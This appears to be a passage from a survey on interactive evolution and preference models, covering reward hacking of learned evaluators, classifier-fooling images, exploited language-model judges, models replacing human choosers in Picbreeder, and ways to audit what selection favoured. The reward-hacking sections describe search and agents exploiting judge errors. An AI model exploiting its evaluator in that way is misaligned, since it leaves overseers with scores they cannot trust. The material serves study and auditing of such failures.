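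A preference model can also be human-readable. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) fits a decision tree, which sorts candidates by a series of simple tests. In its example, a person prefers the middle of three candidates to both others, and the left one to the right one. The tree first separates the right-hand candidate from the other two, then uses the one remaining comparison to separate those. The program then selects the comparison that would add the most information and presents it to the person.

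The Bradley–Terry formula puts every candidate on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle like the one among the best NERO teams. It also hides disagreement when a program pools several people's choices. If half the trainers always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, the fitted gap between A and B is zero, just as it would be if no trainer had a preference.

### How search finds the model's errors

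A preference model is likely to be most accurate on candidates similar to those the trainer compared. Selection moves the population away from these and towards whatever the model scores highest, and a high score may come from an error in the model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that the search can end up in the region where the model is least reliable. True quality, as judged by a stronger evaluator, improves at first and then declines.

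The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the model's score and true quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Generating many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score can make true quality rise and then fall, even if no network is trained on the scores.

A longer search is more likely to find a candidate that ranks highly only because of an error. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 triggers an error large enough to rank it above every good candidate. A trainer who looks at 30 screens of 12 has about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one, and might well reject it on sight. A program that tests 30,000 candidates has a 95 per cent chance of finding one, and will select it.

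In an early demonstration, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), researchers used CPPNs, the kind of network behind Picbreeder, to evolve pictures that would score highly with a classifier trained on handwritten digits. Within a few generations, the classifier was 99.99 per cent confident that some of the pictures were digits, although people could not recognise them. Pictures it labelled as 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those it labelled as 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The search had found features that the classifier associated with each digit.

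Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites 47 contract-analysis cases in which exploiting the judge raised the pass rate from 68.1 to 100 per cent. It also notes that studies of this problem use different tasks and measures, so they support a common mechanism but not a single law for how fast quality declines.

Combining several preference models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes that models with different starting weights can still share the errors that a search finds. The same problem arises when ten trainers all like smooth trails. Another remedy is to ask trainers for new judgements as the population changes, so that the model keeps being trained on the kinds of candidates it has to score.

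### Asking what looks different

People can also guide a search by judging which candidates are alike. Quality-diversity algorithms sort candidates into categories, and somebody has to decide what to sort them by. A robot's final position is an obvious choice in a maze, but it is much less clear which differences matter between pictures of bears.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the categories from questions of the form "Is B or C more similar to A?" A network gives each candidate a position in a small space, where distance stands for difference. If the answer is B, training reduces

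loss = max(0, m + D(A,B) − D(A,C))

where D is the distance between two candidates and m is a fixed margin. With m = 1, D(A,B) = 2 and D(A,C) = 2.5, the loss is 0.5. It falls to zero once C is at least one unit further from A than B is. The program then divides the space into cells and keeps the best candidate in each. It asks more questions as the search goes on, because the first random candidates say little about the better ones that come later.

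Ding and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that had to reach as many points as possible and on a robot exploring a maze. The table shows the percentage of cells that each search reached at any time, with cells based on true position.

| How the program learned what counts as different | Robot arm | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity answers throughout the search | 77.3 | 51.3 |
| Similarity answers at the start only | 62.7 | 37.9 |
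| Best automatic method, without answers | 63.2 | 46.7 |
| True positions supplied | 79.5 | 52.7 |

New answers during the search clearly helped. But the program did not keep everything it found, because the learned categories sometimes treated different positions as the same. As a result, its final collection covered only 59.9 per cent of the cells for the arm and 27.2 per cent for the maze. In a longer search, the program could discard useful stepping stones in this way.

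Despite the method's name, a program rather than a person answered the questions in these runs. It compared the true positions, so its answers were never careless or inconsistent. In another test, with a picture generator, the answers came from DreamSim, a model trained on people's judgements of similarity. People judged the finished pictures in a blind comparison, and 58.4 per cent of their answers favoured the new method's pictures, while 31.9 per cent favoured sets chosen only for how well they matched the request. These judgements are better evidence than the method's high diversity score, because that score also came from DreamSim.

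*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar approach and reports that categories learned from human feedback matched human requirements much better than those learned without it. In both methods, a separate formula measures quality, while the person's answers determine which candidates compete for the same place and therefore which differences the population preserves.

### Picbreeder without people

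Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's users with vision-language models, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the start of each session, the researchers gave the model 100 pictures from the archive, including the top-rated, the newest and some random ones. The session followed Picbreeder's procedure, except that it always lasted 20 generations and ended with a published picture. New instances of the model rated the published pictures. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated every set-up six times with different random seeds.

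They compared the archives on four measures. Object match measures how well the closest picture fits each of 1,824 names of everyday things. Visual spread measures how far a program has to look around each of 100 pictures, chosen to be as different as possible, to take in the whole archive. Spread of meaning does the same with captions a model wrote for the pictures. Tree balance is low when a few pictures have most of the descendants.

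| Measure | Models, standard set-up | Models, 1,000 personalities | Random choices | Picbreeder's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object match | 0.087 | 0.088 | 0.080 | 0.089 |
| Visual spread | 0.614 | 0.665 | 0.612 | 0.681 |
| Spread of meaning | 0.696 | 0.734 | 0.692 | 0.730 |
| Tree balance | 0.235 | 0.476 | 0.540 | 0.363 |

In the standard set-up, the models closed about three-quarters of the gap between random choice and people on object match, but almost none of the gap on visual spread. They could produce recognisable things but kept producing the same ones. Tree balance must be read differently because random choices score highest on it. The models' low score shows that they branched from the same few pictures much more often than people did.

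The prompt helps explain this pattern. Earle and colleagues describe the models as having no explicit objective, but the prompt included an instruction to evolve pictures that "resemble familiar real-world objects". Picbreeder users had no such task. The models came closest to people on the measure that matched this instruction. The comparison is therefore a flawed test of what happens without a shared goal. A fairer test would remove the instruction from the prompt. There is also only one human archive, so nobody knows how much a second group's scores would differ.

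The models also took smaller steps. One of their lineages went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and finally a car, whereas the human lineage went directly from a frog to a car.

Earle and colleagues also swept the weights of a skull that the models had bred. Most changes were fairly smooth and left a recognisable skull, whereas changing the weights of the skull trained by gradient descent damaged it. But no single weight opened the mouth or closed an eye, as some weights did in the human-bred skull. This suggests that NEAT's gradual growth can produce some order without human choice, though the evidence is only one skull, and it is cruder than the human-bred one.

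### Duplicates, favourites and noise

Many of the models' archives contained dozens of near-copies of one form, such as a fox or a fishbone. In early trials, the models could publish at any time, and they published small variations in quick succession even after being warned not to. In response, the researchers set a fixed session length.

Replacing some of the models' choices with random ones made the archives more varied. With a quarter of the choices random, visual spread rose from 0.614 to 0.638 and object match stayed about the same. With three-quarters random, object match fell to 0.084 and the pictures became less sharp. Random choices did little to stop the models favouring the same ancestors. Even when every choice within a session was random, tree balance reached only 0.275, because the models still chose which published picture to start from.

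Memory had an uneven effect. Models that saw only the current screen often published duplicates. Letting them also see the previous step raised object match from 0.082 to 0.087, but a memory of ten steps lowered it to 0.079, about the same as random choice. Several of the ten-step runs filled with views of drinks cans from above. Earle and colleagues suggest that a long record of earlier choices reinforced whatever aim the model had started with. Diversity recovered when the models could see the whole session, but these models were also told to publish something new, so memory may not have caused the recovery.

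Prompting the models with different personalities increased variety the most. Another language model wrote 1,000 short descriptions, such as a liking for whirlpools or a habit of acting like a weary soldier, and the program drew one at random for each session. Ten personalities were too few because each tended to return to the same part of the archive. One, looking for the colour terracotta, published many almost identical reddish squares. With 1,000, a model rarely found a picture that suited its personality and usually had to work with something else. The spread of meaning then matched that of the human archive.

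That result is less impressive than it looks, because between 10 and 20 per cent of the pictures in these archives were busy, mostly grey patterns that people could not interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns fool the models, much as evolved pictures fooled the digit classifier. A model may detect "jealousy" in a meaningless pattern, and a captioning model may describe similar patterns in very different ways, which raises the score for spread of meaning. Captioning the same picture many times would help to test this. Some of the noise is there simply because a few personalities called for it, including one with a preference for bad television reception.

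The results also depended heavily on which model did the choosing. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and often settled on mushroom shapes. Smaller models tended to fill the archive with noise. The models did not tire, but building an archive about as large as the human one, with full memory, would cost around $10,000.

### Evolving agents by comparison

Language models now also choose between versions of other language-model agents. The genome is usually the agent's prompt or the program around the model, which controls what information the agent keeps and which tools it uses. A language model rewrites this text to produce a child, and a numerical reward normally determines whether the child survives. Calculating the reward may require many examples with known answers.

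*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numerical reward with a comparison. A language model compares the parent's and child's outputs on three examples and picks the better one each time. The child survives if it wins at least as many comparisons as its parent. One version, Adaptive Focus, still uses a numerical reward on a small set of labelled examples to choose the next parent.

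Another version, Soft Elo, also chooses parents by comparison. It uses the Elo rating system from chess, which has the same curve as Bradley–Terry on a different scale. A gap of about 174 points gives the higher-rated agent a 73 per cent chance of winning. Each agent starts with 1,600 points. A new child is compared with its parent and three other agents, and gains more points for beating a higher-rated one. Agents with higher ratings are more likely to become parents.

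Liu and colleagues tried both versions on 20 combinations of agent and task, including answering questions from several documents, checking facts and following detailed instructions. Adaptive Focus did better than the full numerical reward in 17. Soft Elo did better in 12, tied in one and did worse in seven, once by nearly 18 percentage points. The paper claims that comparison matched or beat the reward in all 20, but this counts only the best of six versions each time, which favours comparison. Even for Soft Elo, the researchers used labelled examples to choose which stage of each run to report. The experiments therefore show that evolution can often proceed without a numerical reward, but not that a developer can do without labelled examples altogether.

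When the agents were computer programs, comparison alone beat the full reward in only four of ten tests. It beat having the judge score each program separately in eight tests and tied in one. Zhou and colleagues found a similar advantage for comparison. Their judge was right 86 per cent of the time when comparing two solutions to a programming problem, but only 59 per cent when scoring them one by one, because it scored wrong answers too highly.

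Comparisons still depend on what the judge can recognise. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the share of hard programming problems for which the top-ranked answer was correct rose from 23 to 50 per cent over three generations. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, accuracy appeared to rise in mathematics and physics but fell from 75 to 50 per cent in the humanities and social sciences. That last group had only eight questions, so the fall amounts to two answers. It is weak evidence for Zhou and colleagues' explanation that repeated selection amplifies noise when the judge cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

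The instructions for judging can also change during a run. Adaptive Focus let a language model switch between three sets of criteria every ten rounds. At the start of a run, the criteria covered only the accuracy of the final answer, but they tended to drift towards a general impression that included clarity and formatting. This drift makes it easier for agents to be selected for how their answers look.

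### What a better judge contributes

In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) first evolved a judge and then used it to evolve agents. They used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy an item that meets a customer's request. The judge was a program that picked out evidence from a shopping session, asked a language model to assess it and adjusted the resulting score. Over 20 rounds, evolution improved the judge's predictions on 500 clothing tasks with known true scores. Teng and colleagues then froze the judge and, without access to true scores, used it to evolve agents that shopped for other goods, such as garden supplies and electronics.

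In one case, a customer wanted a rug two feet three inches wide and six feet long. The agent bought one in the right colour and within the price limit, but it measured two feet by eight. The true score was 0.83. A judge with fixed written criteria gave the purchase 0.32 and wrongly faulted the price. The evolved judge gave it 0.83 and identified the size as the only problem.

When evolution started from a basic agent, five runs of 40 rounds with the evolved judge reached an average true score of 0.780, compared with 0.697 for five runs with the fixed judge. The gap was slightly larger on new shopping tasks (0.792 against 0.701) and is hard to attribute to chance, even with so few runs. The evolved judge's advantage was much smaller and less certain when the agents had already evolved on clothing tasks.

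The evolved judge helped mainly by leading the search to produce better agents, rather than by picking a better one at the end. Teng and colleagues took all the agents produced under the fixed judge and calculated what a perfect final choice would have achieved. The average would have risen only from 0.697 to 0.705, which closes about a tenth of the gap between the two judges' results.

The judging model could score agents and comment on them at every round. Its scores determined which agent the next rewrites would start from, and its comments identified what the rewriting model should fix. In a separate comparison, agents evolved with both scores and comments scored 0.698, compared with 0.658 for those evolved with scores alone, although Teng and colleagues consider this difference uncertain. Zhou and colleagues found that criticism helped a model fix incorrect programs, while praise had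 almost no effect.

The tenth refers only to the last choice, so it doesn't measure how much selection mattered overall. When choosing among the agents produced under the fixed judge, that judge missed the best one available in an average of 17 of the 40 rounds, while the evolved judge always picked it. Those earlier choices shaped later agents, just as a trainer's choice of parents determines what appears on the next screen.

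Even a perfect judge can select only from the agents that the search produces. In another task, agents pushed a T-shaped block onto a target, and the evolved judge recovered the exact scoring rule. Its agents covered 77 per cent of the target on average, compared with 62 per cent under the fixed judge. Since the judge had the exact rule, the remaining 23 per cent was a failure of search. The scoring rule stayed the same throughout both tasks, so JET does not show that a judge can apply a person's taste to a new kind of task.

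### Whose values does the model carry?

A small preference model that starts with random weights and learns from one trainer's choices mainly reflects that trainer's values. Its designers also have some influence, because they decide which features it can use. Hornby and Bongard's model of a user's preferences between walking robots is one example.

A preference model starts with biases inherited from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the same human choices but started from different language models. Those based on Google's Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, while those based on Meta's Llama tended to give higher scores to words about freedom and achievement. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a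 Gemma-based model ranked forms of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one ranked forms of "Freedom" highest.

More human choices narrowed the difference, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, models based on a third language model, Qwen, differed from the others. The tests used mainly one-word answers, so they do not show how large the effect is in longer ones. Still, a trainer who supplies a few hundred choices should expect the developers' model to determine the answers to most questions those choices do not cover.

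The people who supply the choices may not be the people who use the result. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a reward model inevitably carries its annotators' views about language, which other users may not share. The reward model then applies those views to far more material than the annotators saw.

When a prompted model does the choosing, whoever writes the prompt takes over much of the trainer's role. In the Picbreeder experiment, no trainer's choices guided the search. The researchers asked for familiar objects, and the taste for terracotta came from a personality that another model had written at their request. Where the prompt left the choice open, the result depended on whether the model was Google's or another developer's, as the mushrooms and the noise showed. A trainer who hands over the choosing controls only what they put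 into words, and can't act on preferences that they would recognise but can't describe.

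## How can trainers check what their choices have selected for?

Trainers can estimate their own hidden objective from a log of their choices and the traits of every candidate they saw. They can also run tests they didn't use when choosing, ask somebody else to choose, or inspect the agents' networks or code.

### Separating one preference from another

Trainers can start with the selection differential, S, which is the difference between the chosen robots' average for a trait and the whole population's average. A positive S for speed doesn't prove that the trainer was choosing for speed. If fast robots also drive smoothly, a trainer who cares only about smooth trails will pick fast robots without meaning to.

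Biologists have the same problem when they try to work out which traits help wild animals survive. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, addressed it with the selection gradient, β:

β = P⁻¹S

S lists each trait's selection differential, and P is a table of the traits' variances and covariances in the whole population before selection. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, derives the formula from the reverse relationship, S = Pβ. A trait's differential is its gradient times its variance, plus every other trait's gradient times the covariance between the two traits. Multiplying S by the inverse of P removes the contributions from other traits, so each gradient shows how strongly selection favours a trait when the other measured traits stay the same.

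The following example is invented. Suppose that speed and smoothness have a correlation of 0.6 among a trainer's robots. The chosen parents exceed the average by 0.42 standard deviations in speed and 0.70 in smoothness. With both traits in standard deviations, the variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.6, so the gradients are

speed: (0.42 − 0.6 × 0.70)/(1 − 0.6²) = 0/0.64 = 0

smoothness: (0.70 − 0.6 × 0.42)/(1 − 0.6²) = 0.448/0.64 = 0.70

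Of these two traits, the trainer selected only for smoothness. The parents were faster than average because smooth robots tend to be fast, and 0.6 × 0.70 accounts for the whole 0.42. Speed may still rise in the next generation if the same genes affect both traits. But if a mutation produces a smooth, slow robot, this trainer will probably keep it.

The differential and the gradient can even have opposite signs in real data. Arnold collected 94 bugs on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 alive and 55 dead. The table gives both measures of selection for survival, in standard deviations.

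| Trait | Selection differential | Selection gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Thorax | −0.06 | 0.58 |
| Scutellum (a plate on the back) | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Wing | −0.43 | −0.74 |

The surviving bugs had slightly smaller thoraxes than average, but among bugs that were otherwise alike, those with larger thoraxes were more likely to survive. Bugs with larger thoraxes also tended to have larger wings (a correlation of 0.71), and selection acted strongly against large wings (a strength of 0.74). The correlation with wing size therefore reduces the thorax's own advantage by 0.71 × 0.74, or 0.53, and the other two traits reduce it by another 0.12. Together, these reductions almost exactly cancel the advantage.

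### From a log to a gradient

To apply this to a trainer's log, a program scores each marked candidate 1 and the others 0, then divides each score by the average for that screen. If the trainer marks two robots out of 12, the average is one sixth, so a marked robot's score becomes 6. The program measures each robot's traits relative to the others on the same screen, because those are the robots the trainer compared. It then fits one regression to all the screens together. The method requires no knowledge of the genome. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, considers this separation of selection from inheritance a lasting contribution of Lande and Arnold's paper.

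Estimating these gradients takes a fairly long session. With two robots marked on each of 30 screens, each gradient in the invented example would have a standard error of about 0.15. The preference for smoothness would be clear, but the true gradient for speed could be anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.3. After ten screens, the standard error would be about 0.26. Closely correlated traits are harder to separate. If speed and smoothness were correlated at 0.95 instead of 0.6, the standard error after 30 screens would be nearly 0.4.

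Hersch and Phillips (2004), in *Power and Potential Bias in Field Studies of Natural Selection*, reviewed 298 selection differentials from 17 studies and found that most of the studies were too small to reliably detect selection of the reported strength. They recommend at least several hundred individuals. Thirty screens of 12 provide 360 robots, but many are close relatives, so they carry less information than 360 unrelated ones. A trainer who measures 20 traits should expect about one to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance, so any surprising result is worth checking in a new session.

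### What the gradient can miss

A gradient covers only the traits that somebody measured. In the invented example, if the trainer judged by smoothness alone, the two robots chosen from the 12 would exceed the average smoothness by 1.37 standard deviations. The two the trainer actually chose exceed it by only 0.70, so smoothness explains about a quarter of the variation in the trainer's impressions. The rest could come from carelessness or from other traits. If the trainer objects to loops, which nobody measured, and smooth robots make fewer of them, the regression will wrongly attribute the trainer's choices to smoothness.

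Svensson describes a long-standing recommendation to treat any gradient as a hypothesis to be tested by experiment. In 1982, Malte Andersson cut and glued the tail feathers of male widowbirds and found that longer tails did increase mating success. A similar experiment is much easier with maze robots. The program could smooth the line on the screen without changing the robot's route or stopping point, then record whether the trainer picks the altered version more often.

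Traits may also affect one another. Suppose a trainer chooses robots for speed, and having more limbs makes robots faster. In a regression that includes both traits, the gradient for limbs may be zero, even though adding a limb would improve a robot's chances of being chosen. A straight-line gradient can also miss a preference for the middle of a range, because a trainer who likes medium speed rejects fast and slow robots equally. A regression with squared terms can detect this preference, but it requires more data.

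If the trainer's criteria may have shifted during the session, a program can estimate separate gradients for the early, middle and late screens, though each will be less precise. A change in the gradients does not prove that the trainer's aim changed. Some users of *Deep Interactive Evolution* reported finding one desired trait, breeding variations on it until a second appeared, and then looking for a third. Their gradients would change at each step even if they wanted the same picture throughout.

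Gradients also change when the objective is fixed. In *Morphological Evolution*, an automatic program selected simulated robots only for the distance they travelled. The researchers evolved nine populations of 60 robots for 100 generations at each of several mutation rates, and measured 12 physical traits. The traits that selection favoured varied between populations and from one generation to the next. Four traits of the body explained about 20 per cent of the variation in distance, and eight traits of the sensors, wiring and joints explained about 24 per cent. So the measured traits can give an incomplete picture of even a simple objective.

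### Has anyone tried this on human choices?

No published study appears to have calculated selection gradients from one trainer's choices among evolving agents. The closest work is on digital human bodies. In *The multivariate evolution of female body shape in an artificial digital ecosystem*, Brooks, Shelly and colleagues (2015) started with measurements of 20 American women, randomly altered 24 traits, and let people's attractiveness ratings drive evolution over eight generations.

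Ten of the traits changed by more than one standard deviation. Brooks and colleagues analysed selection within each generation as well as the changes between generations, and both analyses indicated selection for slenderness, especially narrow waists and long legs. Waist-to-hip ratio, which earlier research had emphasised, predicted attractiveness no better than waist size alone. A trainer would hope for this kind of correction from an audit. But the study pooled many people's ratings, and Brooks and colleagues warn that body measurements correlate so strongly that their effects are hard to separate.

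A study of music used a related method. In *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (2012), listeners' ratings decided which short loops of sound reproduced. The researchers analysed the results with the Price equation, which divides the change in a trait's average into two parts:

change = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × d)

Here z is a candidate's trait, w is its number of offspring relative to the average, and d is how far its offspring differ from it. The first term is the selection differential and the second is the change during inheritance. If the chosen parents are 0.70 standard deviations smoother than average but their offspring are 0.50 less smooth than the parents, the population becomes only 0.20 standard deviations smoother. A trainer who looked only at the final population would underestimate how strongly they had selected for smoothness.

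The musical loops improved quickly at first and then stalled, mainly because offspring became less faithful copies of their parents. To check that the music had improved, the researchers had listeners rate loops from different generations side by side. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, the loops' appeal rose for about 600 generations before levelling off. The BEACON Center notes that two traits behind this appeal, rhythmic complexity and clear chords, were highly correlated. A selection gradient could help show whether listeners cared about both.

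### Tests that the trainer did not design

A gradient describes the trainer's preferences but not how well the agents perform. A trainer could find no bias towards smooth trails and still have bred robots that solve only one maze. NERO's battles provided a separate test because the opponents came from other players. For maze robots, someone other than the trainer could choose new mazes and starting points, keep them hidden during breeding, and then count how often each robot reaches the goal.

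Trainers should break down results by task, because an average can hide losses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested 16 language-model agents that automatic evolution had produced. Each agent attempted every task eight times. All 16 solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved, but each also failed every attempt at some tasks that the original had sometimes solved. One agent's success rate on 97 banking tasks rose by 5.2 percentage points even though it lost ten tasks in this way. Only ten of the 16 agents improved on tasks kept out of the evolutionary process.

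Small tests can be almost useless for choosing between similar agents. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines how well evolutionary programs select new skills for language-model agents using only a few trial runs. Selection picked the better of two skills 49.7 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Harmful changes made up 30.5 per cent of the candidates and 62.1 per cent of those accepted, although the estimate was too uncertain to show that selection was worse than chance. By the usual statistical standards, reliably distinguishing between success rates of 50 and 55 per cent takes nearly 1,600 runs of each agent.

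An outside test also reflects a choice about what to measure. If it counts only how often robots reach the goal, it will not show whether they drive too close to people or waste energy. If the trainer uses the results to choose parents, the population starts adapting to the test, which is then no longer an independent check.

### A second trainer

A second trainer can help distinguish personal taste from features of the task. The program would show the second trainer the logged screens without the first trainer's marks, so that both choose from the same candidates. If only the first trainer's choices show a strong gradient for smoothness, that preference is probably personal.

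Agreement is harder to interpret because both trainers may have the same bias. In *Much more than a ratio* (2010), Chinese and Australian men and women gave the same ratings to computer-generated images of 96 Chinese women's bodies. A second judge from either country would have agreed with the first without showing where their shared taste came from. It might be better to give the second trainer different information, such as each robot's finishing time and distance instead of its trail, so that they can't choose trails for their looks.

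Disagreement can also mislead, since people with the same goal may work towards it differently. About a quarter of the users of *Deep Interactive Evolution* chose the pictures closest overall to what they wanted, while others collected traits one by one. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) describes similar differences among users of EvoGraphDice, a program that evolves scatterplots. The researchers logged users' actions and compared the users' scores with the program's predictions, which followed most users' rankings fairly well. Users who scored more consistently settled on a result sooner. A consistent trainer's objective is easier to recover from a log, but that trainer can still be wrong about the task.

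Researchers have also recorded where people look while they choose, as in *Towards a human eye behavior model by applying Data Mining Techniques* (2008). These records could suggest traits to measure, though a trainer may look longest at a candidate they are about to reject.

### Looking inside the agents

Two agents can behave alike in every test and still work differently inside, as the networks behind the Picbreeder skulls did. With a small maze network, a trainer can check which sensors affect the steering, or feed in readings that never occurred during training. If the goal sensors have no effect, the robot has probably learned a route through one maze instead of a way of finding the goal. These checks become harder as networks grow, and a trainer who knows what each connection does may still be unable to predict how the robot will behave in a new place.

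People can read evolved programs, but a single run may produce hundreds. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for understanding and steering a search in which a language model rewrites the programs. Users can suggest a change, merge two programs, or ban one from having further offspring. A second language model explains the code and compares programs.

Before finishing the design, Liang and colleagues interviewed eight software engineers and graduate students while they explored a run of about 50 programs in an existing interface, ShinkaEvolve. The participants felt overwhelmed by scores and code but could not tell what idea each program implemented. Several wanted to step in during a run, though one doubted that merging programs by hand suited the purpose of evolution.

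The main study had 12 participants, three of whom had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant worked on two problems, planning a drone's route and sending computing tasks to servers, using EvoMaestro for one and ShinkaEvolve for the other. They looked for promising programs, described the main strategies and searched for programs that exploited weaknesses in the scoring. Participants rated EvoMaestro higher on all eight questions about understanding and ease of use. Their median workload on a seven-point scale was 3.08 with EvoMaestro and 4.25 with ShinkaEvolve. Of the workload measures, frustration showed the largest reduction with EvoMaestro, while effort and how well participants felt they had done did not differ significantly.

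Liang and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood the search and how demanding they found it, but did not test whether the resulting programs were better. The comparison also combined two changes, because participants could steer the search in EvoMaestro, while in ShinkaEvolve they could only write down what they would have done. Some of the reduction in frustration may have come from being able to steer.

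A longer demonstration shows that inspecting programs can reveal things their scores don't show. One of the paper's co-authors spent about 16 hours over seven days evolving programs to route traffic in a computing cluster. After 92 programs, he noticed that the best ones ran for at most 20 seconds, although the rules allowed 50. He told the language model to keep searching until just before the limit, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging that search with another program's method raised it to 45,000, and the best of more than 200 programs eventually reached 45,800. Evolution might have made the same gains without him, since there was no automatic run for comparison. He was also an unusually motivated user who had given feedback on the design.

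The trainer's own preferences became part of the selection. He banned one program because its line of descent had become much more complicated for little gain, and the scoring function did not account for that complexity. The interface also influenced what he saw. By default, it highlights programs that score at least 15 per cent higher than their parents, and it gives slightly more weight to difference than to quality when recommending merges. Users can change both settings. Liang and colleagues reconstructed his decisions from activity notes, system logs and conversations with the explaining model. Other trainers could keep the same kind of record, so that they have the reasons for their choices as well as a list of them.

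Participants gave the explaining model the highest rating of any feature, but this shows only that they found its explanations helpful. Liang and colleagues warn that such explanations may be plausible but wrong, and that experts may miss the errors, especially outside their own field. A trainer can test an explanation by removing the part of the program that supposedly produces a behaviour and running the program again. If the behaviour stays the same, the explanation is probably wrong, or another part of the program does the same job.
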